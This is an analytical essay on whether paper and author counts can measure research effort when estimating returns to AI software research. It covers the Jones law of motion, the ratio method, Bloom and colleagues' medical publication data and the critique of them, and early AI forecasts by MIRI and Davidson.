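# Paper counts as a measure of research effort in estimates of AI progress

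## Why forecasts of AI progress need a measure of research effort

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are based on comparing how fast the technology has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Researchers can estimate the improvement from the performance of AI systems over the years, but nobody has kept a yearly record of the hours people spent thinking about computer vision or language models. Several influential estimates therefore use the number of papers in a field, or the number of people who wrote them, as a measure of effort.

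Comparing AI progress with research effort bears on what would happen if AI systems did AI research themselves. Companies already use them for parts of the work, such as writing code and generating training data. If they took over all of it, progress could speed up, since better software makes better automated researchers, which find still better software. It could also slow down, because the easy discoveries tend to come first. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a post from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, takes two labels for these outcomes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Progress would "foom" if a proportional gain in AI software yielded a more than proportional gain in the research that the software then does, and "fizzle" if the gain in research were less than proportional. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence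 Explosion?* uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean acceleration that comes from software alone, on a fixed stock of computer hardware.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has to forecast what future systems will be able to do in order to judge their risks. It therefore needs to know whether the rapid gains of the past five years are about to speed up. Its researchers list several things that could stop an acceleration, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

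To forecast whether AI systems that do research will accelerate progress, we need to know how much research effort progress requires, as well as how fast it has been so far. Suppose that a field's software becomes twice as efficient every year, and that its workforce is replaced by AI systems whose number doubles with each doubling of efficiency. If the field previously had to double its staff only every second year to keep up this pace, progress will speed up. If it had to quadruple its staff every year, progress will slow down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) weighs the strength of this feedback against the rate at which further progress gets harder, using a "reproduction number". Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next only when that number exceeds 1. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices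 an acceleration.

### The Jones law of motion

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Economists have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is research output, the level of the technology. For AI it is usually software efficiency, measured by how little computation a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, compared with a starting year. In an example from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on this measure A rose from 1 to 700. The left side of the equation is the proportional growth rate of A. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so a quantity that doubles in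 a year grows at ln 2, or about 0.69. A 700-fold rise over those seven years is a growth rate of 0.94 a year, or a doubling roughly every nine months.

The variable I is research input, the effort that goes into the field in a given period. Ideally it would include human thinking time and the equipment and computing researchers use.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress at a given moment responds to more effort. Doubling effort doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ = 0.5, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work or because some steps have to wait for others. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to estimate the equation, cites a meta-analysis that found the effect to be fairly strong.

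The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve. If β = 0, that growth rate stays the same as A rises. The constant θ (theta) sets the units and the overall pace. It affects how fast A grows but not whether growth speeds up or slows down.

This depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. When A doubles, research becomes harder by a factor of 2^β, so effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ), or 2^(1/r), to keep the growth rate the same. A field with an r of 2 needs 41 per cent more effort for each doubling of its technology, while a field with an r of 0.5 needs four times as much. In steady growth, r is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of input.

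The equation does not fit every scale of output, A. Erdil and colleagues would use it only where exponential growth in effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A. A chess rating, for instance, goes up by a fixed number of points when the program's efficiency rises by a fixed percentage, so it is reasonable to use the exponential of the rating as A, rather than the rating itself.

### The ratio method

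The law has three unknown parameters, and a proper statistical fit needs values of A at four or more dates and the research effort between them. Nobody has these data for most fields of software. Often the only figure available is an average rate of improvement over ten or twenty years.

There is a shortcut for such cases. Write gA for the growth rate of output and gI for the growth rate of input. Taking logarithms of the law gives

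ln gA = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

and differentiating with respect to time gives

rate of change of ln gA = λ gI − β gA.

If A grows at a steady exponential rate, gA does not change and the left side is zero. Then λ gI = β gA, and

r = λ/β = gA/gI.

Two average growth rates are enough to estimate the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same result without assuming that the exponents are constant, and add that it holds approximately when gA is approximately constant. They think AI software progress has been smooth enough to make this a reasonable benchmark, but that it would stop being one if progress really accelerated.

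The line before last also shows the direction of the shortcut's error when growth is not steady. If progress was speeding up over the period, λ gI exceeded β gA, so the true r is higher than the ratio; if progress was slowing, the true r is lower. The error can be large. In computer chess, where the data allow a full fit, the ratio was almost three times too high. Erdil and colleagues accept the shortcut for rough estimates but recommend statistical fits wherever the data can support them.

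Steady growth also makes it hard to estimate λ and β separately. When output and input both rise exponentially, their logarithms are perfectly correlated, and no statistical method can distinguish a field with λ = 1 and β = 0.5 from one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The data determine only the ratio r = λ/β. Real series come close to this. The series for American productivity and research effort that Erdil and colleagues re-examined had a correlation of 0.974, so its 67 years of data were only as useful as about three for separating λ from β. The threshold between foom and fizzle depends only on r, so finding which side of it a field is on does not require separating the two.

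### Why the threshold is r = 1

Suppose that AI systems do all the research. Epoch AI models this by setting research effort equal to the efficiency of the AI systems times a fixed stock of computing power c, so that I = cA. Twice the efficiency means twice as many automated researchers on the same machines. Substituting this into the Jones law gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β).

Whether the growth rate of A rises or falls now depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 41 per cent. The formula then implies that A reaches infinity in finite time, which is physically impossible. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps improving, but its growth rate falls. With λ = 1 and β = 2, each doubling of efficiency halves the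 growth rate.

That derivation rests on three assumptions, and relaxing them moves the threshold in different directions. The first is that the stock of computing power is fixed. If it grows, effort grows faster than efficiency, and progress can accelerate with r somewhat below 1. The second is that A measures efficiency in *running* AI systems, which determines how many automated researchers a given number of chips can support. Much of the available data concerns efficiency in training them, which is related but different. The third is that thinking is the only input to research. In practice researchers test ideas by running experiments, and better software elsewhere may not greatly reduce the resources those experiments need. If the need for experiments slows progress, the simple model exaggerates the case for an explosion, as Epoch AI concedes. I find this last assumption the hardest to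 accept, and it has drawn the most argument.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for a looser link between better software and more research effort. They multiply r by two further factors: how much an efficiency gain improves AI capabilities, and how much better capabilities add to research effort. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the product exceeds 1. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 (one unit on the logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points. Each point has lately added at most about 9 per cent to research effort, an estimate that is based on productivity gains Anthropic's staff reported in a survey and is probably too high. With r at roughly 1, the product is 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or a little under 0.6, so they conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain acceleration, though it seems to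 be strengthening.

### What a paper count stands for

All of these calculations need gI, the growth rate of research effort. A paper count, the number of papers published in a field per year, is meant to track cognitive labour, the hours of skilled thought that went into the field. Cognitive labour is the largest human part of research effort. Paper counts are attractive mostly because they are easy to produce. Papers are public, the records go back decades, and OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly works, tags each paper by subject, so anyone can count the papers in computer vision or reinforcement learning in an afternoon.

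An author count is a different measure, even when it comes from the same database. It is the number of different people who published in the field that year, and it gives someone with ten papers the same weight as someone with one. The two are tied together by simple arithmetic:

authors = papers × (names per paper ÷ papers per author)

If teams get larger while each person's name appears on as many papers as before, the author count grows faster than the paper count, so the ratio method gives a lower r with authors than with papers. Erdil and colleagues used author counts for several software fields, and Forethought likewise describes its measure of effort as the number of human researchers in the field.

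Company headcounts come closer to counting the people who build the leading AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at those companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. But total staff includes salespeople and lawyers, and the companies do not publish how many of their staff are researchers.

Spending covers both people and machines, but it also rises and falls with prices. When a field doubles its budget, part of the money goes into higher wages for the same people. In their 2020 study of research productivity, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing spending by researchers' wages. That may not be enough, since a growing field's latest recruits may be less productive than the people already there. The problem is worse for AI because computing gets cheaper quickly while wages do not, and no existing price index fits that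 mix of computing and labor.

Computing power is the most obvious input that paper counts leave out. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90 per cent of the computing that OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10 per cent to final training runs. They would average the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. They reason that a company that spends its money well will shift it between staff and chips until an extra dollar is equally useful on either, so the shares indicate how much each input contributes. The method is sensible, but the shares are mostly unknown, and they found no data on the share for computing that runs AI systems as research assistants.

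Any of these measures also requires a decision about whose work to count. For chess programs, one could count only the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone who studies game-playing software. The narrow count usually grows faster in a young field because it starts near zero, so it yields a lower r. The broad count includes work that never helped a chess engine. Any boundary is somewhat arbitrary because of spillovers, which are progress from research in a neighbouring field.

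Erdil and colleagues found that researchers can seldom choose a measure of research effort by testing which one best explains past progress. In many cases, no model that uses a measure of effort explains that progress better than a model in which effort has no influence.

### Only drift matters

A paper is a poor unit of labour because some take a few weeks and others take years, yet a count treats them alike. This doesn't matter for the ratio method as long as the average labour per paper stays constant.

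Let P be the number of papers per year and q the number of papers that one unit of effort produces, so that P = qI. The growth rates of q and I add up to that of P:

gP = gq + gI

and therefore the true returns are

r = gA/gI = gA/(gP − gq).

If q is constant, its growth rate gq is zero, and paper counts give exactly the same r as effort itself would, whether q is one paper a year or ten. This holds in the full Jones law as well as in the shortcut, because replacing I with P/q when q is constant changes only the value of θ.

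The estimate of r is biased only if q, the number of papers per unit of research effort, drifts over time. If researchers publish more papers for the same work, by splitting results into smaller pieces or writing faster, the paper count exaggerates the growth of effort and the estimate of r is too low. If a growing share of the work goes unpublished, q falls, the count understates the growth of effort, and the estimate is too high. Growing use of equipment also makes the estimate too high if I is meant to include equipment.

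Suppose software efficiency in some field doubles every nine months, a growth rate of 0.92 a year, while its number of papers grows at 0.60 a year. The ratio method divides the first rate by the second, so r is about 1.54, well above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress.

Suppose papers per unit of labour rose by 0.10 a year. Then effort grew at only 0.50 a year, and r is about 1.85. This drift would be hard to notice from one year to the next, but after a decade the same labour would produce 2.7 times as many papers.

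Suppose instead that papers per unit of published work held steady, but companies did more and more unpublished research. If half of all effort was unpublished and that half grew at 1.30 a year, total effort grew at 0.95. The same record of progress now gives an r of about 0.97, just short of the threshold. r is lower because the unpublished half grew faster than the published half. If both had grown at 0.60, the paper count would have missed half of all research and still given the right value of r.

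An error in the growth rate of effort also affects r asymmetrically, because that rate is the denominator of r. Lowering it by 0.10 raises r by 0.31, whereas raising it by 0.10 lowers r by 0.22, to 1.32. For r to fall to 1, effort would have to grow as fast as efficiency, at 0.92, and papers per unit of effort would have to fall by more than a quarter every year.

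## Medical publications and the finding that ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) counts papers as an input to research, whereas studies of science often treat them as its output. The economists studied whether progress takes more effort than it used to. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. In the Jones law with λ = 1, this equals θA^(−β), so a positive β means that research productivity falls as the technology improves. They report falling productivity in semiconductors, farming, medicine, individual companies and the American economy as a whole. The detailed figures below come from the working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017).

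### Spending divided by wages

In most of their cases, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing each year's research and development (R&D) budget by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives the number of such people the money could have hired. It removes the effect of rising wages, and they argue that it also accounts for differences in talent. A company that has already hired the best people available pays its next recruits less, so its spending grows more slowly than its headcount.

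"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures spending for the national economy as investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books and films. For Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, it adds up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, it uses public and private spending on better seeds, and a broader version adds spending on protection against pests and weeds. For individual companies, it uses the R&D figures in their published accounts.

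The method also worked for the drug industry as a whole, because a trade association has surveyed its members' R&D spending every year since 1970. By 2014, effort on this measure had risen by a factor of 9, while the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 5. But a count of approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one, and it combines all diseases. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study individual diseases, for which research spending figures are hard to get, so they could no longer use spending to measure effort.

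### Counting papers on cancer and heart disease

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical research effort by counting publications in PubMed, a database of medical literature whose articles carry subject headings from a fixed vocabulary. The input for cancer research is the number of publications each year under the heading "Neoplasms", and the inputs for breast cancer and heart disease are the yearly counts under "Breast Neoplasms" and "Heart Diseases". A narrower count includes only the publications that the same vocabulary marks as clinical trials. The paper covers cancer and heart disease because they are the two leading causes of death in the United States, and adds breast cancer to have as narrow a case as possible.

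The output is the years of life saved by a falling death rate. It is the product of three numbers: the share of all deaths that the disease causes, the average years of life lost by a person who dies of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes a fifth of all deaths, the people who die of it lose ten years of life on average, and its death rate falls by 2 per cent, the gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.04 years per person, or 40 years per 1,000 people.

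For the two cancer cases, the death rate is the share of patients over 50 who die within five years of diagnosis. For heart disease, it is the share of all people aged 55 to 64 who die of the disease, because much of the improvement came from fewer people developing it.

Research productivity in these cases is years of life saved per publication, or per trial. Bloom and colleagues used years rather than percentage growth because life expectancy has risen along a nearly straight line, by about 1.8 years a decade since 1950. The medical cases therefore provide no estimate of β or r. Bloom and colleagues leave the β column of their summary table blank for all health technologies because the estimate would depend on the units.

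| Disease and period | Input counted | Rise in input | Input growth per year | Fall in research productivity | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | All publications | 3.5-fold | 4.0% | 1.2-fold | −0.6% |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Clinical trials | 14.1-fold | 8.5% | 4.8-fold | −5.1% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | All publications | 5.9-fold | 5.7% | 8.2-fold | −6.8% |
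| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Clinical trials | 16.3-fold | 9.0% | 22.6-fold | −10.1% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | All publications | 5.1-fold | 3.6% | 5.3-fold | −3.7% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Clinical trials | 24.2-fold | 7.1% | 25.3-fold | −7.2% |

(The working paper's summary table gives −5.7 per cent for cancer trials and −6.1 per cent for breast cancer publications, but those rates don't match the factors here.)

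Dividing the rise in input by the fall in productivity gives the change in output. The years of life saved each year from heart disease barely changed over the period, so the measured fall in productivity comes almost entirely from growth in the number of papers. For cancer as a whole, the years saved nearly tripled, and measured productivity fell 1.2-fold or 4.8-fold depending on which papers one counts. Both estimates use the same patients and survival rates.

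The growth factor for clinical trials on cancer was four times that for cancer publications in general, so at most one of the two counts can have grown in proportion to research effort. Trials are closer to the treatments that save lives, but the broad count includes the laboratory work that produces those treatments. Trials exaggerate the growth of effort if medicine moved from laboratory work towards testing, and the broad count also exaggerates it if researchers came to publish more papers for the same work. Bloom and colleagues report both counts and do not choose between them.

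The small decline in the first row also depends on assuming that λ = 1. An appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" repeats the calculations with λ = 0.75, so that doubling effort raises output by only 68 per cent. The years saved from cancer grew by about 3.4 per cent a year. Three quarters of the 4.0 per cent growth in publications is 3.0 per cent, so research productivity rises by 0.4 per cent a year instead of falling. The other five rows still show a decline.

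The result also depends on the starting year, because in both cancer cases productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell sharply. Each published cancer trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. For breast cancer the figure fell from around 16 to less than one. Bloom and colleagues take this pattern to mean that ideas in some fields may become easier to find before they become harder. The pattern could also reflect the delay between a trial and its effect on survival, since their calculation divides each year's gains by the same year's papers.

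### What the economists doubted

Bloom and colleagues discuss two possible errors. One is that the data might miss more of the research in early years than in later ones, which would make research effort seem to grow too fast. To guard against this in semiconductors, they included firms that few people remember. Intel did 0.4 per cent of the R&D they counted for 1971, so a series that included only today's famous firms would have started far too low. A publication database that covers recent decades better than older ones would produce the same error.

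The other is spillovers, meaning help from neighbouring fields. This help raises measured productivity, so it can explain a decline only if there was more of it at the start of the period than at the end. They know of no evidence that there was.

Bloom and colleagues also dropped several cases because they could not find an input that matched the output. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues note in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the 2020 article lists the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, the efficiency of solar panels, the price of light and the sequencing of the human genome. The price of light fell because of better generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things, and the economists did not know how to combine all that research into one series. Sequencing became cheaper partly because computer chips did. In a passage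 that Erdil and colleagues quote, Bloom and colleagues write that they report the cases in which they felt most confident. That was a sensible rule, but it means they kept the cases where matching input to output looked easiest.

Even in those cases, the result depends on how research effort is measured. For Moore's law, the main estimate is an 18-fold rise in effort between 1971 and 2014. The estimate drops to 8-fold if each firm's R&D counts only in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and rises to 347-fold if only Intel's R&D counts, weighted in the same way. For cotton, research productivity fell by a factor of 3.8 when Bloom and colleagues counted only research on seeds, but rose by 1.3 per cent a year when they added research on crop protection.

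### The critique and the reply

Guzey and colleagues published their essay in September 2021. Their main exercise on inputs takes the 18-fold rise for Moore's law and makes it disappear in four steps:

- Leaving out R&D unrelated to semiconductors reduces the rise to 8-fold. This is the economists' own narrower estimate.
- Semiconductor firms now also make sensors, solar cells and many other products. If the number of such applications doubled, the rise is 4-fold.
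- If software companies drew away the most gifted people, and the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability, each might produce a quarter as many ideas. The rise is then gone.
- If ageing companies became twice as slow at turning ideas into products, effective effort *halved*.

In their essay, Guzey and colleagues present the last three steps as assumptions. They think it implausible that effort stayed constant, and mean only to show how many plausible adjustments the estimate leaves out. The third step would matter less if differences in wages reflected differences in talent, as Bloom and colleagues assume. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies much less than ability. At Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in 1956, the best-paid researcher was the company's founder, one of the inventors of the transistor, and he earned only five times as much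 as the worst-paid.

They also question whether the work of some large firms in the data was relevant. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia together account for about 102,000 of the "researchers" behind Moore's law in 2014, although all three design chips and have other companies manufacture them.

On medicine, Guzey and colleagues mostly criticize how output is measured. Heart disease deaths are counted as a share of everyone in the age group, so heart disease researchers get credit when fewer people develop the disease for any reason, while cancer researchers get no credit when fewer people develop cancer. The essay quotes a code comment in which the economists explain that they first used ordinary death rates for cancer and switched after seeing these rise between 1975 and the early 1990s. Guzey and colleagues conclude that the economists switched to get nicer results. The economists gave a better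 reason in the same comment, that people who no longer died of other causes were living long enough to get cancer. But they still measure the two diseases differently, and they chose the cancer measure after looking at the data.

The economists replied before the essay appeared. They asked whether anyone really believes that the worldwide number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005. They said that anyone who rejects their finding would have to believe something like that. They also explained that they ask about exponential growth because ideas have no natural unit. They argued that if some technologies grew only linearly while effort grew exponentially, this strengthens their case.

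This is a good answer to whether research productivity fell, but it doesn't settle by how much, and forecasts of AI progress depend on the amount. Transistor counts grew by about 35 per cent a year. Applying the ratio method to the 18-fold rise in effort, or 6.8 per cent a year, gives an r of about 5. The 8-fold rise gives about 7, a 4-fold rise about 11, and the count of Intel alone about 2.6. For chips, all these values are far above the threshold of 1. In a field with an r near 1, a disagreement of this size over the input would leave it unclear whether progress could accelerate.

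### Two series that rise together

Erdil and colleagues used the economists' data to test whether the input series helps to explain progress at all. They used the national figures, which measure research input as spending divided by wages rather than by counting papers. Output is American total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. From 1948 to 2014 it grew by 1.41 per cent a year, while research input grew by 5.15 per cent. The ratio method gives 1.41/5.15, or an r of about 0.27, close to the economists' own estimate of 0.32.

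This division produces a number whether or not research affected productivity. Any series that grew by 5.15 per cent a year would give 0.27, even one unrelated to research.

To test for an influence, Erdil and colleagues compared the full Jones law with a version in which λ = 0. Any number raised to the power of zero is 1, so research effort drops out of the equation and the growth of A depends only on A itself:

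(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β)

They added random noise to the law, since real productivity sometimes falls, and looked for the values of λ and β that make the observed history most likely. Letting λ vary always fits the data at least as well as fixing it at zero, so they tested whether the improvement was larger than chance would explain. The p-value was 0.13, meaning that if effort had no influence, chance would produce an improvement at least this large about 13% of the time. The conventional threshold is 5%. Refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data gave a similar result. In six of them λ was negative, which would mean that more research slowed progress, and this suggests a p-value of about 0.06.

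The best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Two standard errors either side gives a range from just below 0 to about 3, so the data are compatible with research effort having no influence, a proportional influence or a much stronger one. The estimate of β was also imprecise, at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. Their ratio, r, is estimated much more precisely, provided that effort has some influence. Among the resampled fits with a positive λ, the median r was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

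λ and β are hard to separate here because productivity and effort rose almost in step, and only the years in which one series strays from their common path help to tell them apart. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ between the logarithms of the two series shrinks the useful sample by a factor of 1 − ρ². With the correlation of 0.974 that factor is about 0.05, which is why 67 yearly observations are worth little more than three.

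Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data are only weak evidence that this input affects productivity, and that this strengthens the critique by Guzey and colleagues. The first conclusion is sound, though there are plenty of other reasons to believe that research drove American productivity. The second is less convincing, because a good measure of effort could easily have failed the same test. If the true λ were 1, an estimate with a standard error of 0.82 would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only about one time in four. Even a perfect record of the hours researchers worked would probably have risen smoothly for decades and had the same problem.

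A failed test does not show whether the input measure or the output measure is flawed. American total factor productivity fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, as Guzey and colleagues point out, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose 38-fold. Even an excellent input measure might show little connection to an output measure that misses so much technical progress.

Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the economists' other cases, but they tested only the national data from that paper. The problem is probably common with paper counts, because the number of papers in a growing field tends to rise smoothly, and so does the technology. A close correlation between the two is therefore poor evidence that the count measures effort. Better evidence would come from a field where effort fell abruptly, for instance because a large funder withdrew, and progress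 then slowed by an amount that could be predicted from the change in papers.

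## The first uses in AI forecasting, 2014 to 2021

AI forecasters used publication figures before Bloom and colleagues used them for medicine. In January 2014, Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick tried to estimate the AI field's size and growth for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Some people at the time forecast AI from how much the field had achieved per calendar year. Muehlhauser and Sinick thought funding, computing power and "quality-adjusted researcher years" were more relevant than calendar years.

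A quality-adjusted researcher year is a year of one person's work, weighted by how good the researcher is. Forecasting with this measure requires a record of how many such years went into the field at various times in the past and what progress they produced. Nobody had that record, so the MIRI study counted things that were easier to find.

### Sizing the field in 2014

Most of the counts came from Microsoft Academic Search, an index that sorted publications by subject. It had separate headings for artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and natural language and speech. Muehlhauser and Sinick gave figures for artificial intelligence alone and with the related fields included, and compared both with computer science as a whole.

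| Measure | Computer science | AI heading | AI share | Share with neighbouring headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications, 2005–2010 | – | – | about 10% | about 20% |
| Journals | 1,360 | 106 | 8% | 13% |
| "Top conferences" | 3,519 | 361 | 10% | 16% |
| Authors | 1.6 million | 0.26 million | 16% | 39% |
| Organisations | 11,338 | 7,125 | 63% | 192% |

They concluded that AI research amounted to about 10 per cent of computer science research. An estimate from funding gave a similar share, but it relied on a guess about how one division split its money. The US National Science Foundation spent $636 million on computer science in 2011, of which $169 million went to a division with three programmes, one of them close to AI. If that programme received a third of the division's money, AI's share was 9 per cent.

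The last row of the table is wrong as a measure of size, since a part of computer science cannot have almost twice as many organisations as the whole. One likely cause is double counting, because an organisation that works on both vision and machine learning appears under both headings. Author counts have the same problem, and the MIRI study treated publication counts as a better measure of the amount of research.

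The study compares AI with computer science partly because this removes some of the error. If an index misses a third of the publications in each field, both counts are a third too low, but AI's share is still correct. For the same reason, a growth rate is unaffected if the number of papers per unit of effort stays constant. The comparison works only if the index treats the two fields alike, which it clearly did not do for organisations.

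Growth matters more than size for forecasting. Publications under the AI heading at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995 (15 per cent or more a year), then grew by about 50 per cent every five years up to 2010 (about 8.4 per cent a year). AI's share of computer science publications stayed roughly the same from 1990 to 2010, with or without the neighbouring headings, so using 10 or 20 per cent as that share makes little difference to the growth rate over those years.

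The choice between papers and money makes a bigger difference. The budget of the National Science Foundation division rose by 530 per cent between 1996 and 2011, or about 13 per cent a year, well above the growth in publications. Inflation accounts for some of that rise, and the budget covers only one American funder, while the publications come from around the world. But a forecaster could have defended either figure as an estimate of the growth in AI research effort.

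Muehlhauser and Sinick wrote that their data could not support a robust conclusion, and that they had not looked at the number of AI researchers closely enough to estimate its growth. Their best substitute was the number of researchers of all kinds in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That number grew by 3.3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2005, but they called it a very weak proxy.

The study never made the adjustment for quality either. Its counts mostly measure how much people published, and its only evidence on quality was that AI's share of prizes was about the same as its share of publications. It counted 6 of the 46 Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science, as having gone to AI work, though its list names seven. Prizes for a handful of people are weak evidence about the average researcher. The study also cites signs that researchers in general had become less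 productive, including longer training and more co-authors per paper, which would make a plain headcount grow faster than effective effort.

### Research effort as a series of trials

A later forecast did use a publication count. Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, is a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy on when researchers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and had since learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived.

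His method treats the search for AGI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α)

Here 1/γ is the estimate before the first trial. The parameter α sets how fast failures lower the estimate, with a smaller α making them count for more. Davidson calls it the number of "virtual successes", as though one had seen that many successes before starting, and he mostly sets it to 1. With γ = 2 and α = 1 the formula becomes Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century answer to the question of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. Applied to AI, Laplace's rule would have given the researchers of 1956 an even chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson considered this absurd. He looked instead at how long other ambitious research goals had taken, including famous mathematical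 conjectures, and settled on 1/300 as his central value. (Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, gives this starting chance as 4 per cent, which is far too high.)

If each calendar year is a trial, 64 had failed by 2020, and the chance of success in the next year was 1/(300 + 64). Multiplying the chances of failure over 16 years and subtracting the result from 1 gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2 per cent, that AGI arrives by 2036.

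Calendar years ignore how many people are working. In the version based on research effort, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total number of researcher-years that the field has ever put in. Davidson derives this from a form of the Jones law with λ = 1:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ equals 1 − β in the notation used so far. Let R be all the researcher-years up to the present. If φ is below 1, integrating the equation gives

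A = k R^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ) = 1/β

Every 1 per cent added to R therefore raises A by about m per cent, however large R already is. The exponent m equals r, the returns to research, when λ = 1. Davidson then assumes that each 1 per cent improvement in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI, so each 1 per cent increase in total effort is also equally likely to do so.

He considered counting each researcher-year as a trial but rejected the idea. When the workforce grows exponentially, most of the researcher-years in any long period fall near its end, so nearly all the probability of success would fall within about 20 years. That is far more confidence than someone who knows so little should have. When trials are percentage increases instead, steady growth in the workforce produces the same number every year, and faster growth produces more.

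The starting chance of 1/300 came from other fields, where the workforce was also growing. Davidson therefore asked how much faster AI was growing than a typical field. He assumed that a typical field grew by 4.3 per cent a year, the rate at which Bloom and colleagues estimated that the number of effective researchers in the whole American economy grew between 1930 and 2014. If AI had grown at that rate, the new version would give the same 4.2 per cent as the version based on calendar years.

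### Where the growth rate came from

Davidson wanted the growth in the number of AI researchers, ideally adjusted for quality, and found no source that reported it. An appendix to Davidson collects the substitutes:

- Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21 per cent a year between 2011 and 2018.
- The number of AI publications in OECD data grew by 9 per cent a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3 per cent a year in the last ten of those years.
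- About 22,400 researchers published in 2019. If there were ten in 1956, this implies growth of 13 per cent a year.
- The Chinese company Tencent estimated in 2017 that there were 200,000 researchers worldwide. The same guess about 1956 implies 17 per cent.
- Peer-reviewed AI papers rose from 10,319 to 88,429 in 20 years, or about 11.4 per cent a year, according to the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field.
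- The philosopher Toby Ord, in an unpublished article, put the growth in researchers between 3 and 12 per cent.

Davidson preferred the AI Index figure, so his central forecast uses a paper count as a measure of the workforce. The alternatives were hardly better. Conference attendance includes recruiters and students, and it rises when the field is fashionable. The third and fourth figures depend on the guess that there were ten researchers in 1956. If the guess were 100, the third figure would be 9 per cent.

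The probability of AGI by 2036 then depends on the growth rate and on the starting chance:

| Growth in researcher-years | Starting chance 1/1000 | Starting chance 1/300 | Starting chance 1/100 | 1/300, if a typical field grows at 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-year trials | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% | 3.6% |
| 11% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% | 5.1% |
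| 16% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 5.3% | 11% | 16% | 7.6% |

(The last column comes from an appendix whose table carries the label 4.3 per cent, but its values match the 8.6 per cent case that the text describes.)

Measuring research effort by the preferred paper count instead of calendar years nearly doubles the central estimate, from 4.2 to about 8 per cent. The estimate more than triples from the lowest growth rate to the highest. The starting chance, which is chosen by judgement alone, matters more. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100 quadruples the estimate at 11 per cent growth.

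A short formula reproduces the third column. Let g be the growth rate of AI research and let k = ln(1 + g)/ln(1.043), which says how many trials AI gets through in the time a typical field takes for one. The probability is then

16k/(299 + 80k)

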